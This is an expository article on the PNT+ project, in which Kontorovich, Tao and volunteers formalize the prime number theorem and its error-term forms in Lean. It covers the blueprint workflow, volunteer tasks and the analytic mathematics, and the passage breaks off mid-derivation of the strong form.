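# The Prime Number Theorem and More: Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao's formalization project in Lean

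## What is the project, and why prove an old theorem again?

Prime Number Theorem and More (PNT+) is a public project to prove the prime number theorem and related results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Its organisers are Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Kontorovich's slides for a 2024 talk, *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics*, they opened the project to volunteers on 31 January 2024 and had a complete proof of the basic theorem on 8 April. Mathematicians first proved the theorem in 1896, and people had already checked it by computer at least four times in other systems. The organisers wanted a particular kind of proof, as well as the mathematics they would have to write down along the way.

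### The theorem

The prime number theorem describes how the primes thin out. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and log is the natural logarithm, then the ratio of π(x) to x/log x tends to 1 as x grows. Roughly one in every log x integers near a large number x is prime.

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The formula x/log x gives about 72,382, nearly 8 percent too few. This is consistent with the theorem, which is only about the limit as x grows. The percentage error does tend to zero, but slowly. A better approximation is the logarithmic integral, which adds up the density 1/log t from 2 to x, whereas x/log x uses only the density at x. The integral gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many.

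Gauss and Legendre both guessed the law from computations around 1800. Chebyshev came close to proving it in the early 1850s, when he showed that π(x) log x / x stays between about 0.92 and 1.11 once x is large enough. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin independently proved it in 1896, as Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006) recount in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*. Both applied complex analysis, the calculus of functions of a complex variable, to the Riemann zeta function.

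Proofs of the theorem usually count the primes with weights. The Chebyshev function ψ(x) adds up log p for every prime power pᵏ that does not exceed x. For x = 10 the prime powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 = log 2520, or about 7.83. In general, ψ(x) is the logarithm of the least common multiple of the whole numbers from 1 to x. At x = 100 it is about 94.0. Roughly one in log x numbers near x is prime, and each prime there adds about log x to the total, so ψ(x) should grow like x. Chebyshev showed that the prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that ψ(x)/x tends to 1. PNT+ states its main targets in this form.

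### What the computer checks

Thomas Hales led the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. His paper *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are far too many steps to check by hand, so people use a proof assistant. The user types definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program rejects any step that does not follow.

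An example on Lean's home page defines a prime as a natural number n greater than 1 such that no k strictly between 1 and n divides it, then proves in a few lines that every number above 1 has a prime factor. Either n is prime, or it has a smaller divisor to which the same argument applies. To avoid starting from such basics each time, Lean users keep a shared library, Mathlib, of definitions and theorems that any later proof can use. Its reviewers are strict about generality and style, so a correct result in a private project may still need a lot of work before it can be added.

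Lean also lets a user state a lemma now and prove it later. The user types "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean issues a warning but allows other proofs to use the lemma. A theorem counts as proved only when no sorry remains in its proof or in any result it depends on. On 1 February 2024, one day after the opening, PNT+ had a formal proof of one case of Perron's formula, an identity from complex analysis, but that proof still depended on unproved lemmas. *Outstanding Tasks, V1* (Kontorovich, 2024) listed the seven small tasks that would complete it.

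Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A mistake in the definition of a prime would leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so somebody has to read the statements. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, says in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that code written by AI also needs certain tests before anyone relies on it.

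### Four earlier proofs

Jeremy Avigad and three collaborators finished the first computer-checked proof of the theorem on 6 September 2004, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They followed an "elementary" proof, meaning one without complex analysis. Such proofs are not easy. In 1921 Hardy strongly doubted that one could exist, and Selberg and Erdős found theirs in 1948.

Selberg's argument works on the error R(x) = ψ(x) − x. Chebyshev's bounds supply some constant a for which |R(x)| is at most ax. Selberg then proved a "symmetry formula", which ties the primes to the products of two primes:

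Σ Λ(n) log n + Σ Λ(d)Λ(m) = 2x log x + O(x)

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over n up to x, and the second over pairs d, m whose product is at most x. O(x) is an error of at most a constant times x. The formula implies that there are some primes, since the left side cannot be zero, but not too many. With much delicate work, one can use it to replace the bound a by a − ka³, for a fixed positive k, once x is large enough. Each repetition improves the bound by less than the one before, but the bounds still tend to zero, which proves the theorem.

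The Isabelle files ran to roughly 30,000 lines, including some number theory that the proof did not need. Avigad and colleagues said that they had worked toward the theorem as fast as they could, and that the proofs needed cleaning up. They said they chose Selberg's proof because Isabelle's library then had only a minimal theory of the complex numbers.

Mario Carneiro chose an elementary proof for the same reason twelve years later. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) describes the work in Metamath, a system with deliberately minimal foundations, where Cauchy's theorem and other deep results of complex analysis were not yet available. Carneiro worked alone and formalized the prime number theorem in about five weeks. The finished proof is 5,100 lines long, and a computer checks it in about a quarter of a second.

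The other two proofs are analytic. John Harrison completed one in HOL Light in 2009, and Manuel Eberl and Larry Paulson completed the other in Isabelle in 2018, by which time its library had grown. Both follow a short proof by Newman. (Carneiro's paper describes Harrison's proof as the 1896 argument, but Eberl and Paulson, who worked from the same source as Harrison, call it a variant of Newman's, as does Kontorovich.) Newman's proof centres on a Tauberian theorem, a type of result used to deduce how the partial sums of a series behave from the behaviour of the function the series defines. An analytic proof needs more powerful tools, but it is considerably shorter and clearer, as Eberl and Paulson (2025) write in *The Prime Number Theorem*, the current edition of their work.

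So people formalized elementary proofs largely because their libraries had too little complex analysis. Mathlib was short of it too, but the PNT+ organisers took that as a reason to choose the analytic approach.

### Reasons for doing it again

The simplest reason was that Lean had no proof of the theorem. The opening chapter of the project's plan, *Prime Number Theorem And*, notes that the theorem was still outstanding on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize. Freek Wiedijk, who keeps the list *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, now credits the Lean proof to Kontorovich, Tao and the project.

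A Lean proof of the theorem already existed, but it was not in Mathlib. In *Prime Number Theorem*, a thread Kingdon (2024) started on the Metamath mailing list, Carneiro said that he had ported his own proof to Lean almost five years earlier. He did not think it should be added to Mathlib. In his view, Mathlib does not need the Selberg–Erdős proof, and the complex-analysis proof brings more related results with it and will be more useful to later projects. His view strongly supports the organisers' choice, since he was arguing against his own work. Kontorovich wrote in his 2024 slides that the theorem was missing from Lean. In his 2025 slides he wrote, more accurately, that it was missing from Mathlib.

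Another reason for the project was Buzzard's plan to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, for which he had a grant due to start in October 2024. Kontorovich expected that work to need the Chebotarev density theorem, and reasoned backwards from there. Dirichlet's theorem on primes in progressions is a special case of Chebotarev's, and even the prime number theorem was not yet available in Lean.

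By Dirichlet's theorem, a progression such as 3, 13, 23, 33, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step share no common factor. In a sharper form of the theorem, the primes divide evenly among the eligible progressions with a given step, so in the long run a quarter of them end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Chebotarev's theorem is a similar result about polynomials, with proportions determined by the symmetries of their roots. For example, x³ − 2 has three roots modulo p for one sixth of all primes p, one root for half of them, and none for the remaining third. Applied to xⁿ − 1, Chebotarev's theorem gives the sharper form of Dirichlet's theorem for progressions with step n.

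The theorems from the prime number theorem to Chebotarev's theorem are linked more by method than by logic. Carneiro, for example, finished Dirichlet's theorem in Metamath on 12 May 2016, almost three weeks before he finished the prime number theorem. The analytic proof of the prime number theorem uses the zeta function, and much the same argument works for related functions called L-functions, which carry information about progressions and polynomials. The organisers therefore insisted on a proof that would extend to more general settings.

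The Fermat motive is now weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The work took 11 days and produced more than 13.4 million lines of code, which Buzzard reported on Xena, in *FLT* (2026), that he had compiled and checked. The proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument rather than the modern route Buzzard had planned. His own project continues, partly because he had promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which the Anthropic proof did not do.

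Filling gaps in Mathlib was itself a reason for the project. When PNT+ began, the library lacked the Fourier inversion formula, and Kontorovich considered complex analysis one of its least developed subjects at the late undergraduate or early graduate level. He had first heard of Lean while teaching a complex analysis course and thought he could help. Part of the difficulty lies in details that lecturers skip. For example, to integrate along a piecewise smooth curve in Lean, someone has to decide whether the corners form a finite set and how to treat the derivative at the ends of each piece. A bad choice makes everything built on it harder to use.

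Tao also wanted to learn how to handle estimates in Lean "in a civilized manner". On 4 February 2024 he asked volunteers to split off any general lemma they came across, even if this meant extra work. One volunteer had been trying to show that a particular function has a finite integral. Within a day or so, that volunteer had two proposals giving general criteria for integrability ready for Mathlib's reviewers.

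### The launch

The project's citation file, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *primenumbertheoremand*, lists Kontorovich and Tao as authors and gives the launch date as 9 January 2024, three weeks before the public opening. The earliest discussions in the project's channel on Zulip, the chat platform that Lean users share, date from 30 January, according to the index of the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. Kontorovich posted a list of seven tasks early on 1 February, and thirteen minutes later Tao added three more from the parts of the plan that do not use complex analysis. Kontorovich recalled in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that many of the people who took up such tasks were software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend.

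Both organisers had thought about large mathematical collaborations before. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao joined the Polymath Project soon after Timothy Gowers started it in January 2009. Gowers would post a problem online, and anybody could contribute. Kontorovich saw a weakness in this arrangement, because as more strangers take part, the leaders must check more work, often in fields far from their own, and are more tempted to take it on trust. In Lean, the computer does this checking. Kontorovich compared a big theorem to a rocket, which nobody would try to build alone, and called PNT+ an experiment in building one.

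The immediate model for PNT+ was a project that Tao had just led. In November 2023 Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which says roughly that a set whose elements have few distinct sums must lie close to a highly structured one. Tao and a group of volunteers formalized the proof in Lean in about three weeks. They shared the code on GitHub, talked on Zulip, and worked from a blueprint, a human-readable proof cut into small linked statements. PNT+ adopted all three tools. Tao (2023), writing in the middle of the earlier project, was struck by how independently people could work. A contributor could prove one lemma without fully understanding the whole proof, and a mathematician who did understand it could improve the blueprint without knowing how Lean works.

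It had three targets, which the organisers came to call weak, medium and strong. The weak version is the bare theorem, that ψ(x)/x tends to 1. The medium version also bounds the difference between ψ(x) and x, with an error term of size x·exp(−c(log x)^(1/10)) for some positive constant c. The strong version replaces the exponent 1/10 with 1/2, which gives the classical error term. The project's entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, lists the strong version and the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions as its objective, and Chebotarev's theorem as a "stretch goal". In January 2026 Tao wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) that Chebotarev's theorem still needed an expert to propose a sensible path.

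## How is one proof divided among many volunteers?

To reach these targets, the organisers had to split each proof into statements that one person could prove in a few days. They also had to track who was working on what.

### From blueprint to merged proof

Many Lean projects keep the blueprint in separate files written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics. Kontorovich instead put the informal statements and proofs in comments in the Lean files, next to the formal versions. When the project compiles, a script that he and Ian Jauslin wrote collects the comments, and Patrick Massot's tool leanblueprint turns them into a web page. *On embedding blueprint TeX within Lean* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives two reasons for keeping the text and code together. Copilot, an AI coding assistant, produced Lean code more easily with the informal text beside it, and Kontorovich could move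 both at once when he reorganised the project.

The web page includes a graph with a node for each definition or theorem and an arrow wherever one depends on another. A light green node has a formal proof that still relies on a sorry somewhere else, while a dark green node has no sorry beneath it. PNT+ used orange for nodes that were ready for somebody to prove. (In the tool's default colours, which Massot described in the Lean community's chat archive, an orange border means "not ready".)

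The colours of definitions caused some confusion at first. A definition needs no proof, so the tool gave it a green background even if nobody had written it in Lean, and only the thin border showed whether anyone had. Jauslin (2024), in *Blueprint colors*, changed this so that a definition turned green only once it existed in Lean. Yaël Dillies, a Lean contributor who is partly colour-blind, found the new colours hard to tell apart, so Jauslin tried a gradient and a dotted border for unfinished nodes.

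Kontorovich says that every one to five weeks he went through the orange nodes and posted a numbered list of "outstanding tasks" on Zulip. He posted seven lists between February 2024 and February 2025. A volunteer replied to claim a task, so that two people would not prove the same lemma. The volunteer then replaced the sorry with a proof and opened a pull request on GitHub, whose servers compiled the whole project with the change. If it compiled, Kontorovich only had to check that the statement was right before merging, because Lean had already checked the proof.

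The automatic build is there because a change to one statement can break a proof elsewhere. On 8 January 2026 Kontorovich added a missing minus sign to a lemma, and Tao merged the change without waiting for the build to finish. The corrected lemma broke a later proof. Tao admitted he had been impatient, repaired most of the damage and left a new sorry for the rest (Tao 2026, *Update on tertiary estimate projects*).

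### Nine tasks from October 2024

Kontorovich (2024) posted the sixth list on 30 October in *Outstanding Tasks V6*. It had nine tasks, which he described as "all not too difficult".

| Task | Volunteer | Claim | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy over the results on L-functions behind Dirichlet's theorem | Michael Stoll | 2 Nov | 25 Nov, in Mathlib instead |
| 2. Bound an integral used to estimate the zeta function | Alastair Irving | 25 Jan | 3 Feb |
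| 3. Remove explicit constants from the file of zeta bounds | Kontorovich | 2 Nov | Still in progress in mid-February |
| 4. Show that a certain function is integrable | Arend Mellendijk | 27 Nov | 11 Dec |
| 5. Compare π(x) with the logarithmic integral | Ruben Van de Velde, then Junqi Liu | Sept; 4 Nov | 5 Nov |
| 6. Compare π(x) with x/log x | Junqi Liu | None | 4 Nov |
| 7. Estimate the nth prime | Matteo Cipollina | 28 Jan | None on the list |
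| 8. Bound the gaps between primes | Aaron Hill and Austin Letson | 25 Jan | By 10 Feb |
| 9. Find primes in short intervals | Aaron Hill and Austin Letson | 10 Feb | None on the list |

Most of the delay came before anyone started work. Tasks 2, 7 and 8 had no volunteer for almost three months, but Irving then needed only nine days, and Hill and Letson needed at most sixteen. Van de Velde had begun Task 5 in September but no longer had time for it, so Kontorovich merged the unfinished work to let somebody else continue.

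Liu found that Task 5 was false as stated. It asked for a proof that π(x) equals (1 + c(x)) times the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x, where c(x) tends to 0. At x = 2 the integral is zero but π(2) = 1, so no value of c(2) works. Liu changed the statement to require the equation only for all sufficiently large x, then used it to prove Task 6 before proving Task 5 itself. Lean allows this because `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof.

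The notation in the informal proof of Task 5 caused further trouble. The proof showed that, for every ε, c(x) = O(ε) once x is large enough. Liu read this as allowing a different hidden constant for each ε, which would make the claim nearly empty, because any bounded function c satisfies it with a constant proportional to 1/ε. Tao explained that the blueprint follows the analysts' convention, under which the constant is the same for every ε unless the O has a subscript. Liu then wrote out the inequalities without big-O notation and finished the proof the next day.

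In Task 2 the mistake was in the blueprint's calculus. Irving redid the integration by parts and got

∫ x^(−σ−1) log x dx = N^(−σ)/σ² + N^(−σ) log N/σ

where the integral runs from N to infinity. The correct formula required an extra constant in the bound, and other lemmas in the file depended on that bound. Kontorovich had already noticed that the constants in the text and the Lean code did not match. He told Irving to prove the bound with any constant that worked, and offered to repair the rest of the file himself.

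### A constant that must not depend on ε

Irving joined the discussion in December 2024 as a self-described newcomer to Lean who was watching out of curiosity. On 8 February 2025, three months after Liu's question and five days after finishing Task 2, Irving noticed the same ambiguity in the formal statements. Several lemmas for the medium version of the theorem let a constant depend on ε when it must not.

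Here ε controls a smoothing. The sum ψ(x) stops abruptly at x, which makes some of the integrals in the proof fail to converge absolutely. The proof therefore uses a smoothed sum, whose terms fade out near x over a range that ε sets. According to Kontorovich, in *Workshop on PNT+*, his slides for a 2025 workshop, the smoothing changes the sum by at most Cεx log x for some constant C. Write D(ε, x) for the size of this change. Leaving out side conditions on x and ε, the two versions of the lemma are:

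| In the Lean file | Needed for the proof |
|---|---|
| ∀ ε, ∃ C, ∀ x: D(ε, x) ≤ C·ε·x·log x | ∃ C, ∀ ε, ∀ x: D(ε, x) ≤ C·ε·x·log x |
| For every ε there is a C that works for all x | There is one C that works for every ε and all x |

The proof eventually lets ε shrink as x grows, so that the smoothing adds very little error. In the version on the left, C could grow as ε shrinks, which the version on the right rules out. If C were 1/ε², for example, the bound would be x log x/ε, which gets worse as ε gets smaller.

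Kontorovich did not see the problem at first, but agreed after Irving spelled out the order of the quantifiers. On 14 February Kontorovich explained that he had systematically used Copilot to turn his informal statements into Lean. He had said that mathematicians must take responsibility for the formalizations an AI proposes, and he admitted that he now had to do so himself.

He also pointed out that someone would have found the error as soon as they tried to use the lemmas. This is fair, because the weaker statements were not enough to prove the medium version. The informal proofs already gave a constant independent of ε, so the mathematics was sound. Still, volunteers could have spent time proving useless lemmas. The workflow relies on a person to check the statements, and in this case that person had also produced them with Copilot.

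Kontorovich's corrected version of one lemma relied on an earlier bound. Irving noticed that the constant in that bound depended on a variable σ, which the proof chose in terms of ε. That constant had to be independent of σ too.

### Why short estimates become long

Tao was surprised at how long Liu's proofs of Tasks 5 and 6 were, since on paper they need little more than the triangle inequality and summation by parts. The length is partly due to notation. Analysts write π(x) = (1 + o(1))·Li(x), where o(1) stands for an unspecified small quantity inside the formula. In Mathlib, big-O and little-o are relations between two functions, so the user has to rearrange this as π(x)/Li(x) − 1 = o(1). Tao had already asked the Lean community about notation closer to what analysts use, and reported a consensus that it would be quite difficult to add.

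Each such relation in Mathlib also needs a "filter", a formal description of how the variables approach their limit. Kontorovich wanted to bound ζ′/ζ at the point σ + it as t grows, while σ stays in a region whose boundary moves with t. At first he did not know which filter would express this, so he carried explicit constants through the whole file. One wrong constant then affected several lemmas. Task 3 was meant to replace all the constants with big-O, but after spending a lot of time on it, he wondered whether to go back to explicit constants. Keeping track of C₁ to C₂₇ in a long proof is annoying for people but easy in Lean.

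Integrals also need more work because Mathlib gives the value 0 to an integral that does not converge, so a formula for an integral does not show that the integral exists. In Task 2, Irving had to apply one theorem to evaluate the integral and another to show that the function was integrable, with all the same arguments. He suggested that Mathlib combine the two conclusions. In Task 4, Mellendijk had to show that a function was measurable, which is a technical condition for integrating it that a paper proof would rarely mention. He found this much more painful than expected.

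An example from January 2026 shows how much depends on what Mathlib already contains. The number theorist Harald Helfgott had supplied a lemma that needed a bound on the integral of F′g over [a, b], where F has a continuous derivative and g is continuous and never decreases. The integral differs from F(b)g(b) − F(a)g(a) by at most the maximum of |F| times (g(b) − g(a)). The proof takes a line or two on paper. One integrates by parts and bounds the integral of F against dg, the measure defined by the increase of g.

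Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, needed 370 lines. It approximated g by polynomials and had to show that these also never decreased. In *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*, a thread started by Tao (2026), Sébastien Gouëzel explained that Mathlib had the measure dg for some increasing functions but not the more general version that analysts use. He saw no mathematical difficulty in building it, but somebody had to choose the definitions. The next day Pietro Monticone, another contributor, gave Aristotle a prompt by Helfgott that stated the argument in terms of dg. Aristotle defined the integral and proved a version of the bound much more directly. Gouëzel thought the result was useful in practice but not general enough for Mathlib.

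### Keeping the project going

The blueprint was incomplete when the project opened. Kontorovich compared it to an image that loads gradually, because each new list of tasks required him to work out the next steps in more detail. On 6 February 2024, a week after the opening, Kontorovich (2024) wrote in *Outstanding Tasks, V2* that contributions were arriving faster than he could produce new targets.

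That dependence became clearer after April 2024, when the basic theorem was finished and the lists stopped for five months. Kontorovich apologised for the delay on 12 September (Kontorovich, 2024, *restarting progress*). He and Vláďa Sedláček had spent the summer proving almost all the theorems in the file of zeta bounds. Tao had told volunteers from the start that they could claim any open node, even one not on a list. Yet no thread in the channel's index (Zulip Chat Archive, *PrimeNumberTheorem+*) has its last message between 8 May and 20 October 2024, which suggests that public discussion largely stopped when the lists did.

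The code needs maintenance even when nobody is adding to it. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a project that stays on old versions cannot use Mathlib's new results. In September 2024 the Lean developer Kim Morrison updated PNT+ to Lean 4.10, and Van de Velde and others updated it to 4.11 the same day. Some proofs broke because they relied on "simp", a command that simplifies expressions using a list of rules, and the rules had changed. Morrison's changes passed the automatic build, but the main copy of the project failed to build after Kontorovich merged them, apparently because its documentation generator was still on an older version. By mid-January 2026 the thread on Mathlib updates had reached 145 messages, making it the second-longest in the channel.

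Morrison also noticed that some files were large enough to slow the build significantly. The worst was the file for the Wiener–Ikehara theorem, the Tauberian theorem used in the first proof. Its main result came around line 2,300, and Vincent Beffara, who had worked on the file, said quite a few of its lemmas were unused.

### The change to GitHub issues

At the end of 2025, Tao could not get the blueprint's web page to build, and the error messages gave line numbers in the extracted LaTeX, not in the Lean files. Kontorovich lost several hours looking for the cause. Tao (2025), in *How to extract the blueprint tex files locally?*, eventually concluded that the cause was probably mismatched tags, the labels that authors typed by hand to link each informal statement to its Lean counterpart. Tao said he would rather keep the blueprint separate from the Lean files. Buzzard, whose Fermat project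 does so, added that under Kontorovich's arrangement contributors lost the immediate warnings about LaTeX errors that an ordinary editor provides. Monticone then found tags in the file for the strong theorem that pointed to Lean theorems nobody had written.

Kontorovich paused all merging while Monticone moved the project to LeanArchitect, a tool Monticone had helped write. The tool keeps the informal text in the Lean files but works out from the code which results depend on which, and whether a proof still contains a sorry. The conversion took about a day, according to *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026), although contributors with open pull requests had to convert those by hand.

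The task lists changed a few days later. On 7 January 2026 Tao posted 14 tasks on Zulip in the old way, for a new part of the project on estimates with explicit constants. Within hours, Monticone asked for a lemma that another volunteer, Snir Broshi, had nearly finished, and Eric Vergo claimed one that Monticone was already working on but had not claimed.

On 9 January, Monticone (2026) announced in *Project Dashboard* a system in which each task is an issue, GitHub's term for an entry in a project's to-do list. A volunteer comments "claim" on the issue to take it and "disclaim" to give it up. Commenting "propose" with the number of a pull request links the proof to the task, and merging the proof closes the issue. The blueprint can link each unproved statement to its issue, so volunteers can find work from the graph. Kontorovich tested the system that evening by claiming the first issue,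 and 19 minutes later he had a proof from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI prover. Tao converted the remaining unclaimed tasks to issues within the hour. The project's entry on Reservoir now directs contributors to a guide for claiming issues.

An issue shows who is working on a proof, but people can still disagree about what to prove. On 12 January Kontorovich changed one of Helfgott's lemmas so that an endpoint was a whole number instead of a whole number plus a half, which let him reuse a result already in the repository. Tao pointed out that several later lemmas depended on the original. Helfgott was asleep in another time zone, and by the time he confirmed that the original was correct, Kontorovich had proved it too.

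Organisers still had to divide up the mathematics. In October 2024 Tao split a long proof about primes in progressions into three statements, because it was written for human readers and was hard to formalize in one piece. In *Prime number theorem in AP*, Tao (2026) offered to do the same for any issue that proved too long. The right size for an issue is hard to judge in advance. Helfgott's lemma with the 370-line proof had been a single issue, and Monticone concluded afterwards that the task had been too coarse for Aristotle.

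## Which forms of the theorem have been proved, and how?

The weak form requires only that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros on the line where the real part is 1. The medium and strong forms require a zero-free region to the left of that line, and a wider region gives a smaller error.

### The weak form

When the complex number s has real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over the positive whole numbers n. The function extends to every other s except s = 1, where it has a pole and grows like 1/(s − 1). For real part above 1 it also satisfies

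−ζ′(s)/ζ(s) = Σ Λ(n)/nˢ

with the same Λ as in Selberg's formula (log p at powers of p), so that ψ(x) is the sum of Λ(n) up to x. The left side blows up at any zero of ζ, which is how the zeros come to affect the primes.

The Wiener–Ikehara theorem turns this identity into a statement about ψ. Suppose that f(n) is never negative, that F(s) = Σ f(n)/nˢ converges when s has real part above 1, and that F(s) − A/(s − 1) extends continuously to the line of real part 1. Then the average of f(1), …, f(N) tends to A. With f = Λ and A = 1, this means that ψ(x)/x tends to 1. The condition on F holds as long as ζ has no zero on the line.

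Michael Stoll had already proved in Lean that it has none, so, as Kontorovich put it in his 2025 slides, Stoll had reduced the prime number theorem to Wiener–Ikehara. The standard proof starts from the fact that 3 + 4cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)² is never negative. From this one gets, for σ > 1,

ζ(σ)³ · |ζ(σ + it)|⁴ · |ζ(σ + 2it)| ≥ 1

Suppose there were a zero at 1 + it. As σ falls to 1, the first factor grows like 1/(σ − 1)³, but the second shrinks at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴. The product would then tend to 0, which contradicts the inequality.

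That left Wiener–Ikehara itself. In a thread that Helfgott (2025) started, *Wiener-Ikehara source*, Tao recalled that he had found the statement but no good source for a proof, and that it was quicker to work one out. His first lemma takes an integrable function g with Fourier transform ĝ and swaps a sum with an integral:

Σ f(n)/n^σ · ĝ(log(n/x)/2π) = ∫ F(σ + it) g(t) x^(it) dt

The left side is a smoothed sum of f(n)/n^σ over n near x. One subtracts the contribution of the pole and lets σ fall to 1. The right side is then the integral of a fixed function times x^(it), which oscillates faster as x grows, so the integral tends to 0. So f behaves on average like the constant A near x. Since f is never negative, one can bound the sharp sum up to x above and below by smoothed sums.

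Helfgott had needed the same lemma for a paper and could not find a published version without unnecessary conditions. He asked whether g had to be continuous, as the Lean version required. Another contributor, Lawrence Wu, removed the condition less than five hours later.

The 51-message thread on connecting Stoll's work to the project ended on 8 April 2024, the day PNT+ completed its proof of the weak form, according to the index of the Zulip Chat Archive.

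The same route works for primes in a progression, such as those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Let χ(n) be 1 if n leaves remainder 1, −1 if it leaves remainder 3, and 0 if n is even, and let L(s, χ) be the sum of χ(n)/nˢ. If f(n) is Λ(n) for remainder 1 and 0 otherwise, then F is half the sum of −L′/L for χ and −L′/L for the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers. Only the second term has a pole at s = 1, and the first has no pole anywhere on the line if L(s, χ) has no zero there. Then A = 1/2, so half of the primes, in the limit, leave remainder 1.

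Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* that they proved the absence of zeros for all such L-functions. By November 2024 Stoll had put the two results PNT+ needed into Mathlib, but nobody finished the argument for more than a year. On 11 January 2026 Tao opened four issues for the missing steps, and on 24 January he announced a complete proof (Tao 2026, *Personal log*). The proof gives the proportions but no error term.

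### From a zero-free region to an error term

The medium form needs a method that keeps track of the error. It uses Perron's formula, an integral along a vertical line that equals 1 for n below x and 0 for n above x. Multiplying by Λ(n) and summing gives

ψ(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ (−ζ′(s)/ζ(s)) · xˢ/s ds

along any vertical line to the right of 1. The size of xˢ is x raised to the real part of s, so moving the line left makes the integral smaller. On the way the line crosses the pole at s = 1, which contributes exactly x. Whatever remains on the new line is the error.

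The proof needs the smoothing here because 1/|s| decays too slowly. The smoothing changes the sum by about εx log x, but it also multiplies the integrand by a factor of size at most about 1/(ε|s|), which makes the integrand decay like 1/(ε|s|²).

Moving a line past a pole normally requires Cauchy's theorem on fairly general curves, which Mathlib did not have. Kontorovich's idea was to use only rectangles. Mathlib already contained a form of Green's theorem by Yury Kudryashov, which implies that a holomorphic function, one with a complex derivative everywhere in the rectangle, has integral zero around the edge. If the function has a simple pole at p, one subtracts a suitable multiple of 1/(s − p). The difference is holomorphic by Riemann's theorem on removable singularities, so only the integral of 1/(s − p) is left to calculate. This avoids having to choose a general definition of a curve,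 but others still face that problem. In the 2025 thread on Wiener–Ikehara, Loeffler said he would happily accept much stronger conditions on the function if Mathlib could handle general paths.

How far left the line can go depends on the zeros of ζ. In October 2024, Kontorovich set the target as a region of width A/L⁹ at height t, where L = log t and A is some positive constant, in which |ζ′/ζ| is at most a constant times L⁹. The ninth power comes from the inequality above. Just to the right of 1, ζ(σ) is about 1/(σ − 1) and |ζ(σ + 2it)| is at most about L, so |ζ(σ + it)| is at least about (σ − 1)^(3/4)·L^(−1/4). At σ = 1 + A/L⁹ this is A^(3/4)/L⁷. Since |ζ′| is at most about L² here, moving left by 2A/L⁹ changes ζ by at most about A/L⁷. For small A this is less than A^(3/4)/L⁷, so |ζ| stays at least about 1/L⁷. The region therefore contains no zeros, and |ζ′/ζ| is at most about L² · L⁷ =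 L⁹ there.

Now move the line left by A/(log T)⁹ between heights −T and T, and leave it just to the right of 1 elsewhere. Apart from powers of log x, there are three errors:

| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Smoothing | εx |
| The line beyond height T | x/(εT) |
| The line that moved left | (x/ε)·exp(−A log x/(log T)⁹) |

A larger T reduces the second error but increases the third. They balance when T = exp((log x)^(1/10)). The factor 1/T in the second row is then exp(−(log x)^(1/10)), and the exponential in the third row becomes exp(−A(log x)^(1/10)) because (log T)⁹ = (log x)^(9/10). If ε = exp(−b(log x)^(1/10)) for a small enough b, all three errors are at most x·exp(−c(log x)^(1/10)) for some positive c, which gives the medium form.

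With a region of width A/log T, the same calculation balances at T = exp((log x)^(1/2)) and gives the strong form. In general, a width of A/(log T)ᵏ gives an exponent of 1/(k + 1).

For large x, the strong form gives a much smaller error bound than the medium form. At log x = 10¹⁰, where x has about 4.3 billion digits, (log x)^(1/10) is 10 and (log x)^(1/2) is 100,000. If c were 1 in both cases, the medium form would bound the error by about one part in 22,000, and the strong form by less than one part in 10^43,000. The actual values of c are much smaller.

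Kontorovich tried AlphaProof on some of the project's lemmas in May 2025. One of them, that |ζ(s)| is at least 1 near the pole, follows immediately on paper. AlphaProof proved it, but Kontorovich called the proof barely comprehensible. AlphaProof also tries to disprove every statement it is given, and *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reports that it refuted "embarrassingly many" of his. Each time he had left out an assumption, and he could usually identify it quickly.

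Most of the remaining work took place at a two-week workshop in New York in June 2025. Its 57 participants spent the second week working on the project's open lemmas, eight hours a day. Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that he then "just put in the last step". On 5 July, Irving (2025) still described the medium form as "very close" in *Things to work on*. The project announced the proof later that month.

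### The strong form

Shuhao Song and Bowen Yao proved the strong form in Isabelle before anyone had proved even the weak form in Lean. Kontorovich estimates that they posted their proof around mid-March 2024. They proved a zero-free region of width 1/(952,320 log(|t| + 2)) and obtained c = 1/3653. At log x = 10¹⁰, this makes the exponential factor about 10⁻¹², far larger than it would be for c = 1.

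To get the wider region, one needs to know how ζ′/ζ behaves near a zero. The Borel–Carathéodory theorem bounds the size of a holomorphic function on a disc if its real part has an upper bound on a larger disc. With its help one can show that ζ′/ζ at s is the sum of 1/(s − ρ) over the nearby zeros ρ, up to an error of size log t. Suppose there is a zero β + iγ. Applying 3 + 4cos θ + cos 2θ ≥ 0 to −ζ′/ζ instead of ζ then gives, for some constant C and every σ slightly above 1,

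4/(σ − β) ≤ 3/(σ − 1) + C log γ

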